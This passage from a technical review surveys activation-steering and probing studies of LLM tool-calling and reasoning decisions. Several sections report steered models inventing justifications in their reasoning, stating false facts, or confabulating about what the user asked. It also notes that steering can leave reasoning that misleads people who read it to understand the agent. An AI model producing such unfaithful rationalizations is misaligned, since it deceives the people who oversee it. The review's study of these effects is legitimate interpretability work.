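| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 22 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 | 1 |
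| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 49 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 | 2 |

At the last layer, steering only raises the target name's score, and the name's output direction does that better. In the middle layers, the steering direction must be changing something that later components use to select the name. Wu and colleagues picked these middle layers because steering had its largest advantage there, which could exaggerate the difference. But when they tested different requests at the same layers, steering still beat the output direction every time.

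In another test, Wu and colleagues used the natural difference between a model's states on two requests. They patched the full difference into one run, then only the part along the steering direction. The full patch had a clear effect at 29 layers across five models, and at those layers the part along the steering direction alone produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The models therefore use this direction even without steering, though it isn't the only one that matters.

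Writing a different tool's name into the prompt is a simpler way to get a model to call that tool than steering. With the name already written, models filled in suitable arguments at least as often as they did after steering. The steering experiments are therefore more useful as evidence about the choice than as a way to change it. The middle layers provide the best evidence, but steering them is less effective than steering the last layer.

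### Steering without a compact circuit

Wu and colleagues also searched for the model components responsible for the choice of tool. They patched one component at a time between requests for different tools and measured how much the score of the original tool's first token changed, averaged over 10 pairs of tools.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 272 | 1,152 |
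| Summed effect of all heads | 73.3 | 25.8 |
| Strongest head | 6.48 (8.8%) | 0.44 (1.7%) |
| Five strongest heads | 16.1 (22%) | 1.45 (5.6%) |
| Strongest MLP layer | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| Pairs switched by steering | 56% | 71% |

Gemma has a few heads that stand out, while Qwen's strongest head has an effect of less than half a point. Steering worked on both models, and somewhat better on Qwen, though the two were almost equal with unique first tokens, at 89% and 90%. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but the Qwen result shows that steering can work where no single head has much influence.

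Comparing shares overstates the difference between the models, because Qwen has four times as many heads, so each would have a smaller share even if the effect were equally uneven. The strongest head has 24 times the average effect in Gemma and 20 times in Qwen. The sums also don't measure the whole decision, because patching one head can change what later heads do, so the same influence may count more than once.

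Patching a layer's entire attention output at the last prompt token restored 44% of the score gap between two tools at layer 23 of Gemma and 41% at layer 24 of Qwen. Patching attention at the words of the request had no effect in those layers, so the relevant information is apparently arriving at the last token by then. In Qwen, several heads in a layer probably deliver it together, so the choice is spread over components but concentrated at one position and in a few layers.

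In 27 of 32 unpatched Gemma runs and 30 of 32 Qwen runs, the last MLP narrowed the lead of the tool the model was about to name. This is a real case of the subtracting MLP described earlier, which a researcher can mistake for self-repair.

Wu and colleagues say they found heads and layers that carry the preference, not a complete circuit. They patched one component at a time, so they didn't test whether a small set of connections could produce the tool choice on its own. Steering doesn't require such a set, because a single push on the total is enough, as in the example of the ten heads.

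### Whether to call a tool at all

A model has to decide whether it needs a tool before choosing one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared this decision with how well each model did without tools. They asked four models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if that model got the question wrong even once. When the models had a calculator or a search tool, their decisions about whether to use it did not match this standard on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The standard is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten may reasonably answer without help.

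Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both probes were often accurate, though necessity was harder to decode for factual questions. In the late layers at the last prompt token, the two probe directions were nearly perpendicular. The necessity probe was right in most of the cases where the model made the wrong decision. They call this a knowing-doing gap, in which the model's activations indicate that it needs a tool but it doesn't call one.

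"Knowing" may be too strong a word for this result. The necessity probe learned from the correct labels, and the model may never use the information that the probe found. For instance, long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe could learn to detect length. Steering along the necessity direction and counting the calls would test this directly. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the action direction, in cases where the model had made the wrong decision. The table gives the share of these decisions that steering corrected.

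| Model and task | Unnecessary calls stopped | Missing calls induced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual questions | 97.0% | 66.2% |

These rates are higher than those for switching tools, but the task is easier because there are only two options, so any change is a change to the target. Cheng and colleagues also pushed each case in the direction they already knew to be right, at a strength chosen after trying several. A push that made the model call a tool on every question would fix 100% of the missing calls but be useless in practice.

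In a more informative test, they tried to correct wrong decisions on new questions by using the necessity probe to decide whether to force or block the token that opens a tool call. Wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. The decoded information is therefore useful, whether or not the model uses it on its own.

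Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found a direction that can be used to adjust how often a model calls tools. They ranked a few thousand questions by how probable a tool call was, averaged the states at the last prompt token for the top and bottom groups, and subtracted the bottom average from the top. Adding twice this vector at every token position in one layer of Qwen3-4B raised the share of questions with a tool call from 7% to 82%. Subtracting twice the vector stopped the calls. In four other models, the same method could lower the share to zero or raise it to 100%, although in two of them some of the extra calls named tools that did not exist.

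The vector had little influence on which tool Qwen3-4B chose. After steering, 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems still went to the calculator, and all its calls on factual questions went to the search tool. The vector also worked on six tools that weren't used to build it, such as translation and email. For five of them, it suppressed calls more strongly than a vector built for that tool. The model therefore seems to represent whether to call a tool and which tool to call in largely separate directions.

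On factual questions, steering added searches mostly for obscure subjects, where the model was most likely to be wrong. With a working search tool, accuracy rose from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. Steering every question by the same amount can have this selective effect if the model is already closer to searching on obscure questions.

Chen and colleagues also tried clamping, which sets every question to the same value along the direction. Clamping raised the call rate of Qwen3-4B to only 16%. They suggest that adding a vector works better because it preserves the differences between questions. The comparison may also have been unequal, because the highest clamped value was only three standard deviations above the average, and adding twice the difference between two extreme groups probably moves most questions further.

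Removing the direction altogether made Gemma-4-E4B call tools on 90% of questions instead of 37%. The states usually have negative values along the direction, so setting those values to zero pushes the states toward calling. Zero is not a neutral value here, just as it isn't in zero ablation of a component, so the increase does not mean that the direction normally suppresses calls.

### A shared bottleneck

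*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, offers an explanation for why such a choice can be steered. The models had to begin each step with a heading, such as one for reasoning or one for running code. The researchers steered only at the marker that opens a heading, just before the model wrote which kind of step came next. On math problems, this cut the average number of tool calls from 3.90 to 0.56 in Mistral-7B and from 1.93 to 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, while accuracy fell by less than three points in both. On questions about current events, Llama's accuracy fell from 56% to 45%, because it needed more of the calls that steering removed.

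Some of the states at tool headings pointed against the vector that controlled them, as expected, but many were nearly perpendicular to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that steering still works because the format forces the decision through a single token.

The same reasoning applies to the last token of any prompt. However many components contribute to the choice of the next token, they all act on it through the final state at that position, so a large enough push there, in the right direction, is almost guaranteed to change that choice. As with copying the whole last-layer state, success doesn't show where the model made the decision.

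There is no such guarantee at earlier layers, because the words of the request are still available at other positions and later attention heads can use them to restore the original choice. A push has to come after most of the relevant information has reached the last token. In Qwen 3 4B, the tool vectors of Wu and colleagues switched 8 of 210 pairs at layer 21 and 125 at layer 24, about where attention delivers the information. In a closely related version of the model, the dial of Chen and colleagues had almost no effect before layer 7 and worked best in layers 21 to 24. In some later layers the dial had a large but erratic effect, and doubling the push could partly undo it.

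The push also has to be in a direction that affects later layers, which may not be the direction that best separates the two groups of states. In a 70B Llama model, a probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings perfectly. Steering along the probe's direction left an average of 1.24 tool calls per math problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference of means at the same length and 1.68 for a random direction. A probe can rely on a tiny but consistent difference between the groups, even if that difference has no effect on later layers. Chen and colleagues give no unsteered figure for the same problems, so it's unclear how much of the reduction any push of that length would have caused.

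The heading vectors were partly specific to the heading format. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector built from headings removed 64% of tool calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, while a vector built from JSON removed only 16% of calls when the model used headings. The bottleneck may be in an equivalent place in both formats even though the same direction doesn't work equally well in both.

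This kind of bottleneck lasts for only one token. Wu and colleagues again steered at the last prompt token, this time to change an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool, and the argument did not change in any of 30 trials. The model writes the city several tokens later and can copy it from the request, so an edit at the end of the prompt is in the wrong place. Models that reason before they act present a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues had to bypass the reasoning in such models before they could read the decision to call a tool.

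## Steering a choice that forms during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing may produce more than a thousand tokens between reading a request and acting on it. If its choice forms gradually over those tokens, steering the model at the last prompt token may be too early to determine the choice. Such a choice is spread across tokens, and it may or may not also be spread across the network's components.

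### Why a changed state may not last

Adding a vector to the residual stream at one reasoning token can affect the final answer in two ways. Later tokens attend to the altered state in the layers above the edit. The edit may also make the model write a different word, which then affects every later token from the first layer up. If the word stays the same, the edit can act only in the first way, and the model continues from text that still supports its original choice.

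*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) describes how a model's attention returns to its written reasoning while it writes the answer to a math problem. Steering models to reread that reasoning in a more orderly way raised accuracy by up to 2.6%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the answer depends on the average of 1,200 reasoning tokens, each of which contributes 1 in favor of LEFT over RIGHT. Lowering the contribution of only 12 tokens by c changes the average to 1 − 0.01c, so c has to exceed 100 before the answer switches. Lowering all 1,200 by c changes the average to 1 − c, so c only has to exceed 1. Real attention is far from even, so editing a few tokens may work if they are the right ones, but someone has to find them first.

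### When the choice settles

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved through a 9-by-9 grid. It had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, its input included the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves. It then reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens and chose LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN.

To find out which move the model favored partway through its reasoning, they cut the reasoning at up to 80 points, added a fixed ending that forced an immediate answer, and compared the scores of the four moves. The commitment point is the earliest cut after which the favored move never changes. If the favored moves at seven successive cuts are UP, LEFT, LEFT, UP, RIGHT, RIGHT and RIGHT, the model commits at the fifth cut.

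Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six switches. The average probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. Commitment came earlier in shorter texts, at 32% of the way through in the shortest quarter and 60% in the longest. In the 753 decisions where the text contained a clear conclusion, the forced answers nearly always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens.

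This measure can be calculated only in hindsight, because it depends on the model's later answers. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the chance of at least one later switch was 8.9%. Someone intervening during a run can therefore estimate how settled the choice is, but can't know that it is final.

The timing also varies considerably between models and tasks. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports a sharp transition, often within a single step, whose position depends more on model family than on task difficulty. In some configurations, 87% of the reasoning came after it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which covers nine models, the hidden commitment and the stated answer often came at different points, mostly because the models kept reasoning after they had settled on an answer. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic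 Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that stable commitment was concentrated near the end of the text. Its models could often give the right answer straight from the prompt but became less able to do so partway through the reasoning, so a model that can already give an answer has not necessarily settled on it.

Okcu and colleagues found little sign that switches follow the correction of a mistaken belief about the grid. If they did, a researcher could try to edit the belief. The researchers asked the model six questions about its situation at each point, and at 682 switches the correctness of any answer changed only 14 times. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

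They also estimated a "belief-action gap", the value the agent loses by not making the best move given the beliefs decoded from its activations. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probe identified the agent's exact location in only 13.1% of held-out cases after reasoning, down from 34.8% before. The gap estimates depend on a rough model of what the agent values, which predicted 45.2% of its moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, where guessing would give 25%.

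### Editing activations and editing text

For the activation edits, Okcu and colleagues chose the last 12 reasoning tokens before the forced answer. A probe there predicted how decisive the model was, measured as

1 − H/log 4

where H is the entropy of the four probabilities. The result is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that knew the length of the reasoning and 0.371 for one that used only the position.

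The researchers then tried to change the move itself. In "transplanting," they used activation patching to copy in activations from a point where the model favored another move. They also inserted a sentence with an instruction to double-check, followed by a statement that the model's current second choice was the correct move.

| Intervention | Forced answer is the intended move |
| --- | --- |
| Steering direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
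| Random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Transplanting a low-dimensional part of the 12-token state | 0% |
| Transplanting the whole 12-token state, best layer | 20.8% |
| One sentence, eventual move below 0.7 | 100% |
| One sentence, eventual move from 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| One sentence, eventual move from 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| One sentence, eventual move at 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

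The last four rows group 201 cases by the probability the model gave, just before the insertion, to the move it would eventually make. The inserted sentence worked in about 89% of these cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the favored move in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from the inserted sentence's content.

Replacing a longer stretch of text also worked. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original move. However, the borrowed text also described a different situation in the grid, so the model may have been making a sensible move for the wrong square, which isn't quite the same as having its decision taken over.

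The probe's success makes the steering direction's failure look more surprising than it is. Decisiveness doesn't depend on which move the model favors, so a model that gives UP a probability of 0.95 is as decisive as one that gives LEFT 0.95. A probe that predicts decisiveness well at some site therefore gives little reason to think that the site controls which move wins. The transplants are more informative because they carry over everything in those 12 tokens, and even they usually failed. The sample may be small, though. The whole-state transplant changed the answer in 25.0% of pairs and produced the intended move in 20.8%, which would fit 6 and 5 pairs out of 24. With 24 pairs, the true rate for the intended move could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

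The comparison also gives the text an advantage, because the sentence named the move explicitly and came immediately before the question, and the requested move was already in second place. Not every text edit worked as well. When Okcu and colleagues told the model to disregard borrowed reasoning, it gave the intended move in only 1.0% of cases.

The model also had no chance to reconsider, because it was forced to answer right after each edit. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested what happens when reasoning continues. They took problems that nine reasoning models had solved correctly, altered each model's own reasoning at one of five points, and let it continue from there eight times. The alterations included wrong steps, false facts and unrelated text. The models mostly recovered, often after writing something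 like "Wait". The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps with more reasoning between them.

These problems had a definite solution that the model could work out again, and a wrong step constrains the final answer less than a named move does. In the grid, the favored move was among the best available at only 76.7% of the cuts, so working the problem out again would lead the model back to it less reliably. Still, the figures for the inserted sentence apply when the model has to answer at once, and they would probably be lower if it could keep reasoning.

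### Steering at every token

A different method had much more success with a reasoning model's decision to call a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used the model's states at the end of the prompt to compute a difference-of-means vector for calling a tool. On new requests, they added a multiple of this vector to the states, both while the model processed the prompt and at every token it generated.

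The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting. Each figure comes from 100 requests that were not used to build the vector. When2Call and BFCL are collections of requests, only some of which require one of the available tools.

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
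| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector that separates true from false statements, with similar activation norms. It flipped no decisions, which is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction. However, this is only one alternative direction, and they describe adding it during generation, whereas the tool vector also acted on the prompt.

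The steering was strong, with multipliers of up to 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. By comparison, a multiplier of 0.7 was enough for the tool vectors of Wu and colleagues.

Probes could predict the decision before the model had written anything. Their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random request that led to a tool call above a random one that didn't, was over 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 0.95 in three. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The predictions before and after reasoning agreed in more than 80% of cases. The early probes may partly be detecting features of the request rather than a decision. For example, some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and a probe could detect that.

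Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning on. The strongest setting induced tool calls on 62% of the When2Call requests with reasoning on and 29% with it off. This is probably because steering every token also changes the reasoning the model writes, and the model then rereads text that supports the new choice.

### How the reasoning accommodates the push

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the model only had a tool for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch in its reasoning, but then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100 and called the tool.

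Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort such changes into six types. On When2Call, the two judges chose the same type for 58 of the cases where steering had induced a call in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of them, the reasoning contained invented support for the call, such as a default value or a wish the user had not expressed. In the other five, it included an obstacle to the call but dismissed it on weak grounds. The judges were told which response came from the steered model and which way the vector pushed, which may have made them more likely to label a change as rationalization.

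Steering to suppress calls, by contrast, mainly lengthened hesitation in 18 of 27 agreed cases. When asked to find a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the steered model reasoned about whether it needed to name a state, then asked the user for more details. On requests where suppression failed, average reasoning also grew from 208 to 477 tokens.

Something similar happens in models without special training in reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five such models on yes-or-no questions, again at every generated token. One model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the stated facts were right but the answer did not follow from them, so the steering must have changed the answer without going through the argument. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering at the answer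 itself may have directly favored one answer token. Stopping the steering just before the answer would test this, but they left that experiment to others. With the one reasoning model in their study, they had some success decoding its answer but little success changing it.

Steering a model does not always make it defend the change in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes an intervention that changed a model's internal record of what the user had asked. The model then confidently misreported the request in its reasoning. An ordinary steering vector did not reproduce this effect at any layer or strength tried, and a vector strong enough to change the topic moved the activations outside their natural range.

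### Why the two results differ

The grid study and the tool study differ in so many ways that no single explanation stands out from the data alone.

| Difference | Grid moves | Tool calls | Evidence that it matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Four | Two | None directly |
| Direction | Associated with a move, at a site chosen for decisiveness | Built from the decision itself | None directly |
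| Tokens steered | Up to 12, in a fixed text | The prompt and everything after it | Indirect |
| Strength | Reported at one representative setting | Three settings | Tested for tool calls |
| Model | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B | Tested between the last two |

The number of options probably explains little by itself. If a push only made the model guess at random, it would hit the target half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. Cox and colleagues saw random pushes approach 50% on their yes-or-no questions. But the control directions produced 3.6% in the grid and 0% for tools, so the model was not reduced to guessing in either study. Counting every changed choice in the grid, not just changes to the target, would raise the result for whole-state transplants only from 20.8% to 25.0%. Having four options could still matter indirectly, because one direction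 can separate two choices, but separating four may take three directions.

Stronger steering has more effect in some cases. As the multiplier rose from 4 to 8 to 12, the share of calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call rose from 16% to 38% to 62%. On the same benchmark, the share of calls suppressed in GLM-Z1-9B stayed at 10%, 9% and 11%. The two models also differed at the same multiplier, but a multiplier of 12 doesn't steer both equally strongly, because their vectors and activations have different sizes.

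The number of steered tokens seems the most likely cause, though nobody has compared short and long windows on the same decision with the same vector. The evidence from both studies is indirect. In the grid experiment, replacing the states of 12 tokens redirected about a fifth of the choices, while replacing nine tenths of the reasoning text made the favored move match the borrowed reasoning in 68.9% of pairs. In the tool study, steering worked better when the model had text to write. The grid experiment kept the text fixed, so the vector could act only through attention to the edited states.

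The model is another plausible reason the vectors in the grid failed. Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict gpt-oss-20b's tool calls before it reasoned, but they did not steer it. They thought it needed a different steering technique because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer sends a token through only a few of many subnetworks. If they are right, the failure may be unrelated to reasoning.

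A positive control would help to settle that. If an intervention already known to work in the same model succeeds with the same code, a failure elsewhere is more informative. Okcu and colleagues note that they had no direction known to work in gpt-oss-20b. Their text edits show that the forced answer could change, and their transplants show that the site has some influence, but neither shows that adding a vector works in this model. One could first try to steer the model's tool calls at every token, then use the same method on the grid moves, and then shorten the window step by step. Until someone does this, the negative result applies only to the directions, layers and window that Okcu and colleagues tried. It also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the decoded information, since a site where information can be decoded may not be a good place to edit it, as Hase and colleagues found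 for facts.

### Decisions that become readable late

Steering with a vector taken from the end of the prompt relies on the choice already being present there. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the choice was mostly absent at that point. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation's text. The probe's AUROC stayed near that level a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

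When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to answer without reasoning, its decision was readable at the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. So when a decision becomes readable depends on how a model is trained and used, not just on its architecture.

The late jump shows only roughly when the model decides. Mendi and Bent probed only four positions within the reasoning, on 196 examples, and a probe at the end can pick up a conclusion that the model has already written down. The early signal was also missing only in short, reconstructed conversations; full conversations had a modest signal before the reasoning began.

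Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found a similar shift for mistakes in tool use. They trained detectors on small sets of MLP neurons to predict unnecessary calls, where no tool fits, and missing calls, where the task requires a tool but the model doesn't call it. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 1 when every error ranks above every correct case. With reasoning on, the score for unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B rose from 0.083 at the end of the prompt to 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. The score for missing calls rose only from 0.831 to 0.948, so those errors were largely predictable before the reasoning began.

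The contrast is less certain than it appears. With the same neutral prompt, reasoning had already cut unnecessary calls from 29.7% to 0.7% of cases, leaving few errors to detect. Average precision rose in all four sizes of Qwen3, but the AUROC for unnecessary calls fell from 0.927 to 0.743 in the 8B model.

Ke and colleagues steered the models only with reasoning off and only when a detector predicted an error. They intervened at the last prompt token and the first five generated tokens. Averaged over six models, unnecessary tool calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on tasks that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Steering six tokens is evidently enough when the model decides right away, but we don't know whether it would be enough if the model reasoned for several hundred more tokens before deciding.

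Good detection did not guarantee control in this study either. The detectors recognized calls with wrong arguments fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90, but steering did not change how often such calls occurred. Random sets of neurons detected errors almost as well as the selected ones, but steering vectors built from random sets were mostly much less effective.

### Choosing when, where and how to intervene

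Before building a steering vector, a researcher can make the model answer immediately at the end of the prompt and at several points in its reasoning. If the answers at the end of the prompt usually match the final ones, and a probe there predicts the final answer clearly better than a classifier given only the text, a vector built from activations at that point is a reasonable start. If the early answers match the final ones only late in the reasoning, the vector should be built from activations there, and the effect of steering at the prompt will probably fade.

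Steering throughout the reasoning avoids having to choose between steering early, when the model may later reverse the effect, and steering late, when the text already written makes the choice harder to change. However, it also makes the reasoning longer and leads the model to invent facts. The steering that worked on tool calls was strong enough that side effects are a serious concern.

If the aim is to change the reasoning, steering should stop before the model answers. If the new choice persists, the effect is coming from the reasoning text or the altered internal states behind it. If it disappears, the vector was probably just making an answer token more likely. When only the next action matters, it may be enough to steer briefly at the token where the model either opens a tool call or starts a reply, because that token determines which one happens. But the agent may then do the opposite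 of what its finished reasoning supports, and if that reasoning stays in its context, it could reverse the decision at its next step.

Brief pushes are also suited to changing how a model reasons. In one example from *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025), a model was about to try an alternative approach, but a push at the boundary between steps kept it on its original one. It still reached the correct answer, so changing the next step does not necessarily change the outcome.

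Anyone who can edit the reasoning text should try that first. Adding a sentence requires no access to activations and no search for a layer or strength, and it had far more effect than steering vectors in the one study that tried both. The sentence should name the intended action and come near the end of the reasoning, with the answer following immediately, because the model may return to its original choice if it keeps reasoning. Measuring the edit's effect also requires a control. Mendi and Bent found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the apparent effect came from disrupting the format.

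Activation steering makes more sense than inserting a sentence into the reasoning when the same tendency must change across many requests, when the text must stay untouched, or when the aim is to learn what the model's states do. It can, however, mislead anyone who relies on the reasoning to understand the agent. Readers can see an inserted sentence, but a steered model may give a fluent reason for its action that is unrelated to the vector that caused it.

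## Measuring whether steering works on each input

Studies of steering often report one number for hundreds of inputs. Suppose a vector raises the lead of the intended answer by 2 on 65 out of 100 questions and lowers it by 1 on the other 35. The average change is

(65 × 2 − 35 × 1)/100 = +0.95

Over a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, even though this result looks like a success. It can look worse if we count how many answers changed. If the intended answer started 3 behind on the 65 questions, it is still 1 behind after steering, so none of those choices changes. If it started 0.5 ahead on the other 35, all 35 switch to the wrong answer.

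### Four measures

Let m be the model's score for the intended answer minus its score for the alternative. The effect size on one input is

Δm = m with steering − m without steering

An input is anti-steerable if Δm is negative. A vector that pushes each input up or down at random would make about half of them anti-steerable, so a share near 50% means no control.

The target flip rate counts changes in the choice itself. It should be reported with the number of flips in the other direction, because a vector that corrects 30 choices and makes 28 others wrong gives a net gain of only two.

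Side effects need separate measures. Researchers commonly measure fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model is worse at predicting the steered text. To measure general ability, they often compare scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with and without the steering vector.

### How often steering goes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that average results concealed large differences in how steering affected individual inputs. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality or goals, and steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They added each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the intended answer's lead at each strength, and used the line's slope as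 their measure of steerability. In several of the sets, the slope was negative for almost half the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The models were easier to steer toward answers labeled with one letter than the other, and the favored letter differed between sets. "Yes" and "No" had a similar effect. These effects appeared even though the training examples used each option equally often.

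Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts to encourage or discourage the behavior. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, especially in Qwen. Vectors transferred best between prompts that already led the unsteered model to behave similarly. This is a problem because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven types of training prompt to see whether better prompts would solve the problem. Some had the answer filled in, some included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, some included five worked examples, and some combined these. For each of 36 datasets, they built vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every prompt type steered the model in the intended direction on average,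 but 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends this work. In its six most steerable datasets, average effects were between 2.12 and 3.15, but 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs were still anti-steerable.

Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behavior. If the representation alone made an input hard to steer, most vectors should fail on it, but results for individual inputs agreed much less between prompt types than results for whole datasets did. For some pairs of prompt types, the inputs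 that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other.

### When one vector fits many examples

When each question has one activation with the intended answer and one with the other answer, a difference-of-means vector is the average of the differences within these pairs. It fits a question well if the difference for that question points in a similar direction.

Suppose two examples differ from their opposites by (4, 3) and (4, −3), each of length 5. The average difference is (4, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both. If the differences are instead (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8), each still has length 5, but their larger components cancel out when averaged. The average is only (1.4, 0), and its cosine similarity with each is 0.28.

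Braun found this pattern across the 36 datasets. Steering had larger effects and fewer inputs were anti-steerable in datasets where the differences aligned more closely with their average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. (The ratios in the example are 1.25 and 3.6.) Variation in length did not distinguish reliable datasets from unreliable ones, though the differences were somewhat longer in the reliable ones.

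Cancellation also shortens the vector. Braun mostly added vectors at their natural length, so some of the smaller effects may come from adding a shorter vector. This matters less for the anti-steerable share, since shortening a vector usually doesn't change which way it moves a score.

A second predictor was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction:

d' = distance between the group averages / standard deviation within the groups

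d' is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation. If the averages are 2 apart, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d' of 4 and the groups barely overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives a d' of 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering was more reliable for behaviors with a higher d'. Trained classifiers could separate the groups almost completely even for less steerable behaviors, but Braun fitted and tested them on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will nearly always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

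Newer models show a similar relationship. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used six models and 38 datasets, and divided the squared length of each steering vector by the total variance within the two groups. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability and accounted for about 58% of the variance in steerability. They measured steerability as the slope of the average lead, so the ratio predicts how strong the average effect will be, but not how many inputs will go wrong.

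Low agreement between examples doesn't prove that the behavior itself lacks a common direction. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, point out that in yes-or-no datasets each difference has two parts:

difference = behavior part ± word part

The sign depends on whether "Yes" or "No" is the answer that shows the behavior. In the example above, the first number could represent the behavior and the second the answer word. The behavior part would then be identical in both examples, even though their similarity is only 0.28.

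High agreement doesn't guarantee reliable steering either. When Braun used instructions without filling in an answer, the differences between paired prompts were so consistent that ten pairs produced nearly the same vector as the full set. But those vectors steered no more reliably than the others. Every pair contained the same instructions, and their effect on the activations may account for much of the agreement.

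### Choosing layers without testing them

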